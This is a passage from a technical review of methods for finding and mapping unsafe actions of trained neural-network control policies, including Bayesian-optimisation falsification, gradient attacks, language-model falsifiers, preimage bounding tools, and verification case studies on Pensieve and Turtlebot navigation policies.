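Suppose the search takes a tenth of a second to choose each test. If each test is a simulation that takes a minute to run, this overhead is negligible. A search with 200 tests takes under three and a half hours, while it would take more than a week to run the 10,700 random tests that would probably reveal a violation as rare as the example policy's. If each test is a 10-microsecond pass through a small network, random sampling can run 10,000 tests in the time the search needs to choose one. Random sampling may well find a violation sooner when the question is about single decisions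 of a small policy.

### Results on trained controllers

The minimum and maximum used to combine the parts of a property create kinks, which a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel fits badly. Ghosh and colleagues therefore fit a separate Gaussian process to each part and then combine their lower confidence bounds.

The first test was to find the smallest value of max(sin w + 0.65, cos w + 0.65) for w between 0 and 10. That value is about −0.057, so a slightly inaccurate search would miss the violation. With separate Gaussian processes, the search settled on the minimum after about five steps in all 15 repetitions. With a single Gaussian process, it took more than 35 steps and failed to reach the minimum in five of the 15.

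They then tested controllers trained with the reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO and DDPG. Each method got 200 simulations per run, and they repeated each experiment ten times. In the Reacher task, a PPO controller moves a robot arm to a target, and the search could vary six numbers describing the target and disturbances to the arm. Separate Gaussian processes consistently found the most violations, while random sampling found none in three of the ten runs. The worst value averaged −0.1283 with separate Gaussian processes and −0.1212 with one.

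The other task was mountain car, in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. The search varied five settings, including the starting position and the engine's power. For the PPO controller, a single Gaussian process found fewer violations than random sampling. Ghosh and colleagues explain that the surrogate was so far from the true function that its suggestions were worse than random ones. With separate Gaussian processes, the search found far more violations than either alternative.

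The average worst values on mountain car were −0.5435 with separate Gaussian processes, −0.3902 with a single one and −0.04379 with random sampling. Ghosh and colleagues cite these values as further evidence that the single Gaussian process did badly, but if the last value is right, the single process found much worse violations than random sampling. That value may be a misprint for −0.4379, since it has one more decimal place than the others. In either case, separate Gaussian processes found the worst violations on average.

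Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021), in *Supplement for Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, compared three ways of finding failures in PPO policies with two hidden layers of 64 units. They ran each method 20 times with 200 tests per run. The table gives the average number of failures per run, with the standard deviation where they report one:

| Task | Random search | Grid search | Bayesian optimisation |
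|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 ± 2.41 | 11 | 80.1 ± 1.85 |
| LunarLander | 1.7 ± 2.67 | 3 | 40.85 ± 5.14 |
| BipedalWalker | 35.6 ± 6.58 | 39 | 40.6 ± 4.08 |
| CartPole | 123.7 ± 5.33 | 159 | 174.4 ± 0.51 |

Bayesian optimisation helped most where failures were rare. On LunarLander, random search would need about 4,800 tests to find as many failures as Bayesian optimisation found in 200. On BipedalWalker, the difference of five failures is smaller than the standard deviation of random search. On CartPole, 62% of the random tests failed, so random testing was enough to show that the policy was flawed. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta add that biased random sampling might have done better, but they did not test it.

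These counts are a poor guide to how often a policy fails, because the search deliberately returned to conditions where the policy had failed before. The random tests put the pendulum policy's failure rate at about 1%, not the 40% that its 80 failures in the search might suggest.

### Many failures, many inputs and sudden jumps

A high count can also consist of one failure found many times. Once a search has found a low value, it keeps testing the states around it, because they usually have low bounds too. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta therefore cut each failure out of the search space. From the lowest point, they look along each input in both directions for the nearest place where the number returns to zero, and they remove the box between those places. They do this only when the random seed of the environment is fixed, since the same settings could otherwise lead to a different failure. The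 box only roughly fits the failing region, so if a different failure lies in one of its corners, the search will never find it.

Bayesian optimisation can outperform random sampling even with many inputs. Ghosh and colleagues also tested a simple linear controller that has to stop a car before an obstacle, using 100 sensor readings as inputs. In 250 tests, Bayesian optimisation found more collisions than random sampling did, and its worst collision was about twice as severe as the worst from random sampling. Compressing the 100 inputs into fewer dimensions made the search less effective. This problem is probably easier than the number of inputs suggests, because readings that place the obstacle too far away all affect the car in the same way. A failure that required several inputs to have particular unrelated values would be much harder to find.

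Discrete actions cause a different problem in simulated runs. Even if the scores change smoothly, a tiny change in the starting state can switch an early action from left to right, which may change the rest of the run. The value for the whole run then jumps, and a smooth surrogate will predict intermediate values that never occur. Fitting a separate Gaussian process to each part of the property doesn't help, because each part can jump too.

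### Following the gradient

A tester who has the weights can compute which small change to the state would reduce g fastest. Gradient attacks, developed to fool image classifiers, use this information. The fast gradient sign method changes every input once by a fixed amount in the direction that reduces g. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and moves back into the state set whenever a step leaves it. Sherlock runs a related local search between solver calls.

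On the example policy, the result depends on the starting point and the step size. Steps of 0.0002 lead from any start below 0.702 to within 0.0001 of the tip, where the command is at least 1.04. This takes about 1,750 steps on average. From any start above 0.702, the steps lead to x = 1 and a command of 0.2. A single step of 0.1 would almost always jump over the spike. Starts to the left of the spike succeed only because the ramp rises towards it. If the ramp sloped down instead, only starts inside the spike or to its right would succeed.

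Gradients are harder to get for a whole run, because many simulators don't provide them. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, train a neural network to imitate the simulated system and attack that network instead. They replay each counterexample on the original system. If it is spurious, they exclude it and search again. They also offer a decision-tree surrogate, which takes less computation to build than a neural network and makes it easier to find several counterexamples.

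Gradient attacks usually search for small changes around one state. Ghosh and colleagues object that such changes are often not meaningful for a moving system. A physical system may never produce the exact combination of sensor errors that an attack requires. This objection matters less if the state set contains only combinations that can occur.

### Searching with populations and with the game itself

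Other directed searches use neither gradients nor a surrogate. Simulated annealing takes random steps and sometimes accepts a worse result to escape a local optimum. The cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts its sampling distribution towards the most promising tests. Genetic algorithms keep a population of tests, combine and alter the best ones, and repeat. Elimelech and colleagues note that genetic algorithms can handle discrete inputs, which the other methods generally can't without changes.

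In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) tested agents that had learned to play Super Mario Bros. They first ran a search program without the agent. It tried sequences of actions, backing up whenever Mario lost a life, until it completed the level. The places on the successful route where it had backed up are dangerous but survivable, and Tappler and colleagues call them boundary states. They then replayed the route up to each boundary state, gave the agent control for 40 steps, and recorded whether it lost a life.

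The agent with the largest set of actions failed about 38% of these tests, while one that could only run and jump to the right failed about 10%. Starting agents slightly before or after the boundary states revealed further failures. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training the agents took several days on a cluster.

Because this search uses only the game, the same tests can compare many agents. But an agent might never reach some of the chosen states in its own play, so a failure rate of 38% applies only to those states. The method also needs a successful route, which may be hard to find in a less predictable environment.

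Tappler and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm to generate varied routes through the game. Generating the routes took a few hours. They let the agent take over at different points on these routes and compared its reward with what the original route would have earned. Agents with higher rewards tended to fail less often, with a correlation of −0.7. Among the agents with little training, however, the safest one had the lowest reward.

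### The ARCH-COMP contest and a language-model falsifier

Since 2017, developers of falsification tools have compared them in an annual contest, ARCH-COMP, on simulated systems such as an automatic gearbox and an aircraft that must avoid the ground. Two of the systems have neural-network controllers, one for a levitating magnet and one for a steam condenser. According to the *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), participants run the tools on their own machines and submit the inputs that made a system violate a requirement. An organiser then checks that the inputs do cause the violations.

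*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) tests a new kind of search on 21 requirements from the 2025 contest. A language model reads the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of up to ten earlier simulations, and proposes the next test. The main experiments used GPT-5 mini with a limit of 100 simulations per run, while the contest allowed other tools 1,500.

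In the contest, the tool FReaK had the best result on 20 of the 21 requirements. It fits a linear model to the system and uses mixed-integer linear programming to find the input that comes closest to violating the requirement in that model. Ψ-TaLiRo, the entrant based on Bayesian optimisation, did not have the best result on any requirement.

The language model ranked first on 14 requirements, including two ties, and found nothing on four. This selection shows in how many of ten runs each method succeeded and how many simulations a successful run took on average:

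| Requirement | FReaK | Language model | Uniform random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds | 10 runs, 4.8 | 10 runs, 1.0 | 0 runs |
| If engine speed stays low, car stays below 50 for 8 seconds | 10 runs, 6.2 | 10 runs, 4.7 | 10 runs, 251.3 |
| Gearbox stays in first gear for 2.5 seconds after each shift into it | 10 runs, 8.7 | 0 runs | 1 run, 923.0 |
| Magnet settles near its target position | 10 runs, 2.0 | 1 run, 97.0 | 10 runs, 38.6 |
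| Condenser pressure stays within its limits | 10 runs, 45.1 | 0 runs | 0 runs |

Breaking the speed limit in the first row requires full throttle and no braking, which is easy to guess from the input names. When Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, only numbered inputs and no requirement, it needed an average of 25.2 simulations and failed in one of ten runs. With the names and the requirement, it needed an average of 1.4. Engineers can supply similar hints by hand. ATheNA, another contest entrant, lets them write a scoring function that favours promising inputs, and its developers' function for this requirement favours high throttle and little braking.

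The language model's lower limit of 100 simulations doesn't explain its result on the magnet. If random sampling needs 38.6 simulations on average, it has about a 93% chance of succeeding within 100, whereas the language model succeeded in one run out of ten. A plausible reason is that common sense about magnets isn't enough to predict which changes of target will make a particular trained controller fail. Finding unexpected actions of a trained policy is more like this problem than like the speed-limit one, so the 14 first places are weak evidence that a language model would find them.

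On the gearbox requirement, the number that guides the search stays at fixed levels such as 0.5 because gears are discrete, so it gives even a capable optimiser little help. The language model is also slow. It took 81.8 seconds per test on the gearbox system, so 100 tests would take over two hours. That is acceptable for slow simulations but pointless for a policy that runs in microseconds.

There may soon be newer results than those of FReaK and the language model. Two new tools, CRLFal and GLLMPro, entered the 2026 contest, and FReaK did not take part (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*). CRLFal trains a reinforcement-learning agent to cause violations, rewarding it during the simulation for behaviour that contributes to one.

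### After an empty search

A directed search that finds no violation does not by itself prove that none exists. If 200 independent random tests show no violation, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most 1.5%. The same result from 200 directed tests would not support this claim, because the search chose the tests and may have ignored most of the state set. A tester who wants both the bound and a directed search can begin with a random sample fixed in advance, compute the bound from that sample alone, and then continue the search from it.

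Ghosh and colleagues prove a stronger result under an extra assumption. If the lower confidence bound is above zero everywhere, the property holds for all settings in the search space with probability at least 1 − δ, for a chosen δ. The proof assumes a known limit on the RKHS norm, which is large for functions that vary more sharply than expected under the kernel. A larger limit requires a larger β.

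For the example policy, a dozen tests on the line with a long length scale and √β = 2 would probably put the lower confidence bound above zero everywhere, and the tester would declare a false property verified. The policy breaks the theorem's assumption. With a squared exponential kernel, every function with a finite norm is infinitely smooth, but a ReLU network has kinks, so no value of β would be large enough for the theorem to apply. Some rougher kernels allow kinks, but the uncertainty then shrinks more slowly and the search needs more tests.

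If a network's weights are known, a limit on its slope can be computed from them instead of guessed. This is a different kind of limit from the RKHS norm, but it can turn tests into a proof, as it does with an evenly spaced grid. At x = 0.5, the example policy's command is 0.1, which is 1.4 below a limit of 1.5. Because the policy's slope limit is 1000.2, the command cannot exceed 1.5 at any state within about 0.0014 of that one. About 360 well-placed tests of this kind cover [0, 1] and prove that the command never exceeds 1.5.

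The proof needs more tests if the slope limit is loose. Adding up the largest possible contribution of each unit in the example policy gives a limit of 0.2 + 1000 + 2000 + 1000 = 4000.2. This is four times the true maximum and raises the number of tests to about 1,430. Bound propagation with linear bounds proved the same claim with 10 pieces, because it uses the weights to follow each unit separately. A tester who can compute a slope limit also has the information a verifier needs, and the verifier will usually make better use of it.

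For a whole simulated run, the tester also needs a slope limit for the simulator, and the limits of successive steps multiply. If each step can increase a small difference between two states by 10%, the limit after 100 steps is a factor of nearly 14,000, even if the real system would never amplify the difference that much.

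## Measuring and mapping the states that lead to an action

A verifier returns the same verdict, "violated", whether a policy breaks its limit in one state or in half of all states. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* points out that if two networks both fail, the verdict doesn't show whether one has a small patch of violations and the other several large ones. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) add that with a list of the violating states, engineers could put those states into the training data or block the policy's action there.

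The preimage of an action is the set of states in X that lead to it. Dividing the preimage's volume (a length for one input, an area for two, and so on) by the volume of X gives the rate at which the action is chosen when states are uniformly distributed over X.

For action B in the example policy, the preimage is the interval from about 0.70086 to 0.70114, with a volume of 0.00028. The preimage of action A is the rest of the state space, which is in two separate pieces.

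### Exact enumeration

Within a region where a ReLU policy's on-off pattern stays the same, "the policy takes action B" is a linear inequality, or several if there are more than two actions. The states that satisfy it form a polytope, which is a bounded polyhedron. Exact enumeration goes through all the regions and returns the union of these polytopes. For the example policy there are four regions:

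| Region | Command | States that lead to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.700 | 0.2x | None |
| 0.700 to 0.701 | 0.2x + 1000(x − 0.700) | Above 0.70086 |
| 0.701 to 0.702 | 0.2x + 1000(0.702 − x) | Below 0.70114 |
| 0.702 to 1 | 0.2x | None |

The three steep units have eight possible on-off patterns, but only four occur. The output consists of two polytopes that meet at x = 0.701, although one would be enough because the preimage is a single interval.

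Marzari, Corsi and colleagues describe another exact method, which can use any sound and complete verifier. The verifier checks whether a box contains a state that violates the property and whether it contains one that satisfies it. If it contains both, the method halves the box and repeats the checks on each half. Otherwise the whole box is either safe or unsafe, and adding up the sizes of the unsafe boxes gives the violation rate. On the example policy, 28 splits leave only two undecided pieces, with a total width of 0.000002. The verifier finds the spike in the first box it checks.

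Each question is already NP-hard, and the number of boxes can grow very quickly. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting violations is #P-complete by relating it to 3-SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every condition in a given set holds, where each condition involves three variables. The original proof that verification is NP-hard turns a 3-SAT problem into a network, with each solution corresponding to exactly one violating input. Counting those solutions is a standard #P-complete problem, and a fast way to count violating inputs would solve it. An exact map of the violations also gives their number, so computing the map is at least as hard as counting them.

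According to *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee even an approximate count of violations, within a constant factor of the true number, unless P = NP. Such a count would be zero only if there were no violations, so computing it would also settle the NP-hard question of whether any exist. Random sampling avoids this difficulty because it bounds only the absolute error. It can estimate a rate to within one percentage point for any network, but it can't distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹² from zero.

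### Outer and inner bounds

Most methods therefore approximate the preimage. An outer bound contains every state that leads to the action and possibly others, while an inner bound contains only states that lead to the action but may miss some. For a forbidden action, they answer different questions:

| | Outer bound | Inner bound |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the answer certain? | Outside it, the policy never takes the action | Inside it, the policy always takes the action |
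| How often, for uniform states? | At most its share of X | At least its share of X |
| What if the bound is empty? | The policy never takes the action in X | Nothing follows |

Proving that a policy takes the desired action in at least 90% of states requires an inner bound on the states that lead to that action. An outer bound on the states that lead to any other action provides one, because every state outside it leads to the desired action. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) says that outer bounds can't prove such claims about proportions, but this is true only of outer bounds on the states that lead to the desired action.

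Their method, which they later extended in *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), gets both kinds of bound from the linear bounds that verifiers use. Between x = 0.7009 and x = 0.7012 in the example policy, only the 0.701 unit can switch, and a straight line below the command falls from 1.0402 to 0.9402. The line stays above 1 up to x = 0.70102, so every state from 0.7009 to 0.70102 leads to action B. This inner bound misses the states between 0.70102 and 0.70114, which also lead to B.

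For an outer bound, PREMAP uses a line that bounds the command from above. The result depends on the slope α of the line that bounds the 0.701 unit from below. With α = 0, the upper line stays above 1, so the outer bound is the whole piece. With α = 1, the upper line falls to 1 at 0.70114, and the outer bound is exact. A verifier would tune α to tighten the bound on the highest or lowest possible output, whereas PREMAP tunes it to make the inner bound as large, or the outer bound as small, as possible. With more inputs, the lines become planes that cut a polytope out of the box.

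If the bounds are too loose, PREMAP splits the piece with the largest estimated gap between the bound and the true preimage. It estimates the gaps by sampling states. A bad estimate leads to a poor choice of split, but the polytopes remain correct.

Sampling can matter more when the user wants to prove a proportion, because finding the exact volume of a polytope takes a lot of computation. The 2023 version first estimates the total volume by sampling, then computes the exact volume when the estimate reaches the required proportion. The algorithm printed in *PREMAP* leaves out the exact step, so a proportion it reports as proved still depends on a sampled estimate.

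Zhang and colleagues tested both bounds on policies trained by reinforcement learning. For a CartPole policy with two hidden layers of 64 units, the inner bound covered 75.5% of the preimage with 66 polytopes and took 31 seconds. The outer bound was 24.6% larger than the preimage, used 22 polytopes and took 11 seconds.

### Letting sampled states guide the splits

ε-ProVe, the method in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, replaces the verifier's answers with samples. It starts with the whole state set and treats each box as follows:

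1. Draw n random states from the box and run the policy on them.
2. If they all satisfy the property, record the box as safe. If they all violate it, record the box as unsafe.
3. If the results are mixed, halve the box and return to step 1 for each half.
4. Leave out any box that is still mixed when its sides have shrunk to a chosen length ε.

The experiments used n = 3,500 draws per box. If more than 0.5% of a box violates the property, the chance that all 3,500 draws miss the violations is below 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 40 million. Even with 10,000 boxes, we can therefore be more than 99.9% confident that every box recorded as safe is at least 99.5% safe.

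The remaining 0.5% can contain the action that the tester is worried about. On the example policy, 3,500 draws from [0, 1] have a 37% chance of missing action B, in which case ε-ProVe records the whole interval as safe and stops. If a draw lands on B, the method splits the interval and takes new samples, which can miss B again. Counting both cases, the entire preimage of B has about a 47% chance of ending up inside a "safe" box. The guarantee still holds, since the preimage takes up far less than 0.5% of the box.

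A second guarantee sets a minimum on the share of the safe set that the method finds. If the safe set consists of boxes whose sides are at least k times ε, this minimum is ((k − 2)/k)^d, where d is the number of inputs. But the theorem requires ε^d to be greater than the permitted error of 0.5%. With five inputs scaled to between 0 and 1, ε must then be above 0.34, so k can be at most 2 and the guaranteed share is zero.

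On one two-input network, ε-ProVe recorded 78.5% of the state set as safe in 0.4 seconds, while an exact count took 234 minutes and gave 79.1%. On a property of one ACAS Xu network, it took 26.9 seconds to map 97.47% of the state set as safe, in 2,462 boxes. A million random draws for the same property took 0.6 seconds and put the safe share at 99.25%. Plain sampling is the better choice when only the safe share is needed, but the map is worth the extra time if it matters where the safe states are.

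### Fewer boxes from a random forest

Thousands of boxes are hard to inspect, so *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents RF-ProVe, which looks for fewer, larger ones. RF-ProVe runs the policy on 20,000 random states and trains many small decision trees to predict whether the policy takes the chosen action. Each tree divides the state set into boxes. RF-ProVe keeps the boxes in which every training state led to the action, then tests them with new states and discards any box where a new state leads to a different action.

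The second test matters because a box with only a few training states can look pure by chance. For a LunarLander policy, adding the test reduced the share of the returned region that led to other actions from 3.54% to 0.3%, and the number of boxes from 190 to 42.

RF-ProVe draws about 1,380 new states per box, so a box in which more than 0.5% of states lead to other actions has at most a 0.1% chance of passing. The 0.1% limit applies to each box separately, whereas ε-ProVe's sample size covers all its boxes together. A forest of 500 trees can produce 8,000 candidate boxes, so up to eight bad ones could pass on average. Drawing about 3,170 states per box would bring the chance that any bad box passes below 0.1%.

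RF-ProVe also skips the second test if a box already contains enough training states. Those states are not an independent sample, because the tree used them to choose the box. The coverage theorem is of little practical use here, since it would require over a billion training states for a policy with four inputs and trees as deep as those in the experiments.

### Sampled ranges inside a verifier

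PT-LiRPA, from *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, uses samples to tighten bound propagation. Bound propagation needs a range for the sum entering each hidden unit, and these ranges usually get too wide in deeper layers. In the paper's small example, a network with two hidden layers, interval propagation encloses the output in [−56, 32], although the true range is about [−33, 18.9]. PT-LiRPA runs the network on random states, records the smallest and largest sum entering each unit, and computes the linear bounds from these narrower ranges.

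The linear bounds are valid at every state where all the sums lie inside their sampled ranges. If the bounds rule out the unsafe action, the policy can take it only where at least one sum falls outside its range. Suppose the network has 100 hidden units and, for states drawn from the sampled distribution, each sum leaves its range with probability at most 0.01%. Then the probability that at least one sum leaves its range is at most 1%, and so is the probability of an unsafe action. About 200,000 draws would support this claim with 99% confidence, using the simplest calculation, which adds up the possible errors of all the units.

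The paper's stronger claim, that the sampled ranges hold for all states with high probability, depends on the extreme value theory described earlier. PT-LiRPA would not help with the example policy because that policy has only one hidden layer, and bound propagation already gives the exact range of each sum there.

In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues present PT-LiRPA as a way to bound the probability of unsafe actions. The original PT-LiRPA paper is about robustness, meaning whether a network's output stays the same when its input changes slightly. On image classifiers, PT-LiRPA certified perturbations up to 3.31 times as large as one earlier probabilistic method did and up to 2.26 times as large as another, with at least 99% confidence.

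### Coverage, error and time on four tasks

The survey compares several of these methods in a table taken from the RF-ProVe paper. VCAS is a set of nine collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, and its figures are averages over the set. The number of pieces comes from the original paper:

| Task | Method | Pieces | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
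| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| CartPole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 s |
| CartPole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| CartPole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 s |
| LunarLander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12.2 s |
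| LunarLander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

Coverage is the share of the preimage that lies inside the returned pieces, and error is the share of the returned pieces that lies outside the preimage. The survey labels the first column "coverage of the unsafe preimage", but the original paper defines the preimage as the set of states where a particular action (or a pair of actions, for Dubins rejoin) scores highest, whether or not those actions are unsafe.

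The methods stopped once they reached a target coverage, which was 90% for VCAS and Dubins rejoin and 75% for the other two tasks. A method that stopped at 75% might therefore have covered more if it had kept running. The original paper estimated coverage from 10,000 random states. If half of them lay in the preimage, the standard error would be about 0.4 percentage points, so the three approximate methods are effectively tied on VCAS.

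Exact enumeration took almost two hours on networks with a single hidden layer of 21 units. Zhang and colleagues report nearly the same time for it, 6,363 seconds, compared with 10.8 seconds for PREMAP. They note that the exact method can't handle the CartPole, LunarLander and Dubins rejoin networks, which have two hidden layers of 64 or 256 units.

PREMAP's result on Dubins rejoin may be due more to its settings than to the method. In their own experiments, Zhang and colleagues limited it to 1,000 rounds of splitting, and the 1,002 pieces suggest that it reached the same limit here. When the target was 75%, it succeeded with 677 pieces in 590 seconds.

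RF-ProVe always returned the fewest pieces or tied for the fewest, but ε-ProVe was faster on CartPole and LunarLander. The counts are also not strictly comparable. The RF-ProVe paper says all the methods return axis-aligned boxes, but PREMAP's polytopes can have slanted sides.

The best method depends on what the map is for. An error of 0.3% hardly matters to someone looking for regions where the policy needs more training. An engineer who wants to switch off a safety monitor inside the mapped region needs a proof, and only PREMAP's error of zero provides one. The other two figures don't rule out a spike like the one in the example policy.

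Image inputs are still difficult. In the 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues mapped the perturbations of a handwritten digit that a small classifier still labels correctly. When every pixel could change by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, their method covered 75% of the preimage in about five minutes. With a limit of 0.09, it covered 16.5% in more than eight minutes.

### Reading a small policy as a decision tree

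For a very small policy, the exact regions can replace the network. Checking whether each unit is on, layer by layer, produces a decision tree with a linear inequality at each branch and a linear formula at each leaf. For the example policy, the tree tests whether x is above 0.700, 0.701 and 0.702, and its four leaves are the rows of the first table in this section. In the discrete version, the tree simplifies to one rule: the policy takes action B if x is between 0.70086 and 0.70114, and action A otherwise.

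This tree agrees with the network at every state, apart from rounding. A tree trained on sampled states, like those in RF-ProVe, can miss the spike entirely.

The exact tree can have up to 2ⁿ leaves for n units. It may become hard to read long before it is too large to compute, because each question can involve all the inputs. An engineer learns little about why the policy turns left from a question such as "is 0.8 times the speed minus 1.3 times the angle above 0.2?"

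### Searching over discrete states

Some policies receive only discrete inputs, such as a robot's square on a grid and whether a door is open. A program can map the states that lead such a policy to an action without looking inside the network. It starts from one state, changes one factor at a time, runs the policy on each new state, and continues from those where the action is the same. When it finishes, it has found the whole region of states connected to the starting state that lead to that action. The states just outside the region show which changes alter the decision. STACHE, published in December 2025, uses a search over discrete state factors.

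The result is exact because the program runs the policy on every state it reports. The amount of computation depends on the number of states in the region. Four factors with ten values each give 10,000 states, while twelve such factors give a trillion.

The search can also miss other regions where the policy takes the same action. Suppose that x in the example policy can take only multiples of 0.0001. A search for action A that starts at x = 0.5 finds all 7,009 states up to 0.7008, then stops because the policy takes B at the next state, 0.7009. It never reaches the states above 0.7011, where the policy takes A again. Starting the search from several states would help find such regions.

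If the real inputs are continuous, the result also depends on the grid's step size. With steps of 0.01, the grid contains 0.70 and 0.71 but nothing in between, so the search would report that the policy always takes action A even if it takes a different action between those two values.

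## Studies that apply several methods to the same policy

The example policy shows how the methods can differ, but how much they differ on trained policies has to be measured. The most direct evidence would be a study that ran Sherlock, random sampling and Bayesian optimisation on one trained policy, but no such study has been found. Mazouni and colleagues, who reviewed 18 papers from 2018 to early 2023, describe violation rates from a verifier and tests chosen by Bayesian optimisation as separate lines of work. Ghosh and colleagues, and separately Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, gave Bayesian and random search the same number of tests in their experiments, but neither group included a verifier.

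Existing studies compare a verifier with only one or two other methods. A fair comparison gives every method the same policy, state set, property and computing time. The state set alone can determine the result. For the example policy, random sampling needs about 3,570 draws on average to find a command above 1 if it draws from [0, 1], but only about 36 if it draws from [0.70, 0.71].

### A bitrate that is never the most likely choice

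Pensieve is a policy trained by reinforcement learning that sets the quality of streaming video. Before the player downloads each piece of video, Pensieve receives 25 numbers, including recent download speeds, the amount of video in the buffer and the previous bitrate. It outputs a probability for each of six bitrates, and the player samples one according to those probabilities. Earlier researchers had run Pensieve on a limited set of recorded network conditions and noticed that it hardly ever chose two of the six bitrates, even when conditions seemed ideal for them.

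Dethise, Canini and Narodytska, in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification* (2021), tried to prove this for one of the two bitrates, 1200 kilobits per second. They wrote the network, which has about 110,000 parameters, as a MILP and gave it to the commercial solver CPLEX. They left out the final softmax, which preserves the order of the scores, and compared the scores directly. For each bitrate j, a binary variable p_j is 1 exactly when the score of 1200 is at least as high as the score of j. Requiring the six variables to add up to 6 means that 1200 must have the highest score or tie for it.

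They began with conditions that should favour this bitrate: a steady download speed of 1200, a previous bitrate of 1200, and a buffer neither especially full nor empty. The solver found no state in which 1200 was the most likely choice. They then removed as many of these conditions as they could, and the result still held with only the four most recent download speeds fixed at 1200 and every other input unbounded.

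In their introduction, Dethise and colleagues claim more broadly to have proved that no input makes this bitrate the most likely choice. The proof they describe covers only states in which the last four speeds are exactly 1200. It probably extends to a speed of 1201, since the scores change gradually, but they don't report how far the 1200 bitrate's score is below the highest score, so readers can't tell how far the proof extends. They give no proof for a steady speed of 1500.

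They also give no running time for this property, saying only that most took less than 20 seconds. In a related test, they asked whether a decision could change if one group of inputs took arbitrary values. These queries took 7 to 13 seconds, except for one about download times, which reached the one-hour limit. When they let only the four most recent download times vary, the solver proved in about 7 seconds that the decision would stay the same.

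The recorded runs could not show whether Pensieve avoided the 1200 bitrate or had just not been run in conditions where it would choose it. The proof rules out the second explanation at a download speed that matches the bitrate, which is where it matters most. But it doesn't show that the choice is rare, because an action that is never the most likely can still have a probability of almost 50%. The evidence that players rarely sample 1200 comes from the recordings.

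The two kinds of evidence used different states, and one concerned how often the player picks a bitrate while the other concerned which bitrate ranks first. The study therefore can't show whether a proof was a quicker way to learn this than further sampling. A tester could have fixed the same four inputs, set limits on the other 21 (there is no uniform distribution over unbounded inputs), and drawn those 21 at random. Repeating the test at other speeds would have checked the broader claim with little computation, because one state where 1200 ranks first would refute it.

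Dethise and colleagues also verified RL-Cache, a policy that decides which files a server should keep. Its activation function is curved, so they replaced it with one made of straight-line segments and proved properties of the modified network. They observed that the replacement generally left the output unchanged. Any guarantee for the original network therefore depends on that observation as well as on the solver.

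### 780 navigation policies with high success rates

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) ran a verifier and a gradient attack on the same sets of states. They trained policies to drive the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot, to a target without a map. Each policy is a network with two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs. It receives seven distance readings and the direction and distance of the target, and chooses between moving forward, turning left and turning right. They kept 780 policies that had succeeded at least 96% of the time in training, 260 from each of three learning algorithms.

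They checked six properties with Marabou. Three forbid the policy from moving forward when an obstacle is within 18.5 centimetres, either straight ahead or 30 degrees to one side, and the robot has room to turn. The other three forbid endless turning on the spot. In one of these loops, the robot turns right and then left, back to where it started, and in the other two it turns the same way for twelve steps, completing a full circle. The policies are deterministic, so in unchanging surroundings a robot that returns to its starting position will repeat the loop forever.

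Of the 780 policies, 752 violated at least one collision property and 778 violated at least one of the six properties. The right-left loop alone could trap 619 policies. Collision queries usually took seconds, and queries about the right-left loop usually took minutes. Queries about full circles usually took hours, and about 29% of them reached the 12-hour limit.

These results are compatible with a success rate of 96%, because one state is enough for a violation and Marabou doesn't report how many others there are. Amir and colleagues confirmed on a real robot that policies they had rejected behaved badly. How often the robot would encounter the violating states in ordinary use is unknown.

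They describe their verifier as finding flawed controllers that "cannot be detected otherwise using existing, incomplete methods". Their own comparison contradicts this for collisions. They ran a gradient attack on all 780 policies and counted the collision properties for which each method found a violation, out of three per policy:

| Learning algorithm | Policies with a collision violation | Violations found by Marabou | Violations found by the attack |
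|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 | 765 | 405 |
| Reinforce | 256 | 761 | 671 |
| PPO | 236 | 600 | 345 |
| All | 752 | 2,126 | 1,421 |

The attack found 1,421 violations, two thirds of the total. A policy can have at most three, so these violations belong to at least 474 policies and possibly to all 752. One violation is enough to reject a policy, so the attack may have been nearly as good as the verifier at identifying policies to reject. Amir and colleagues do not report in how many policies the attack found a violation.

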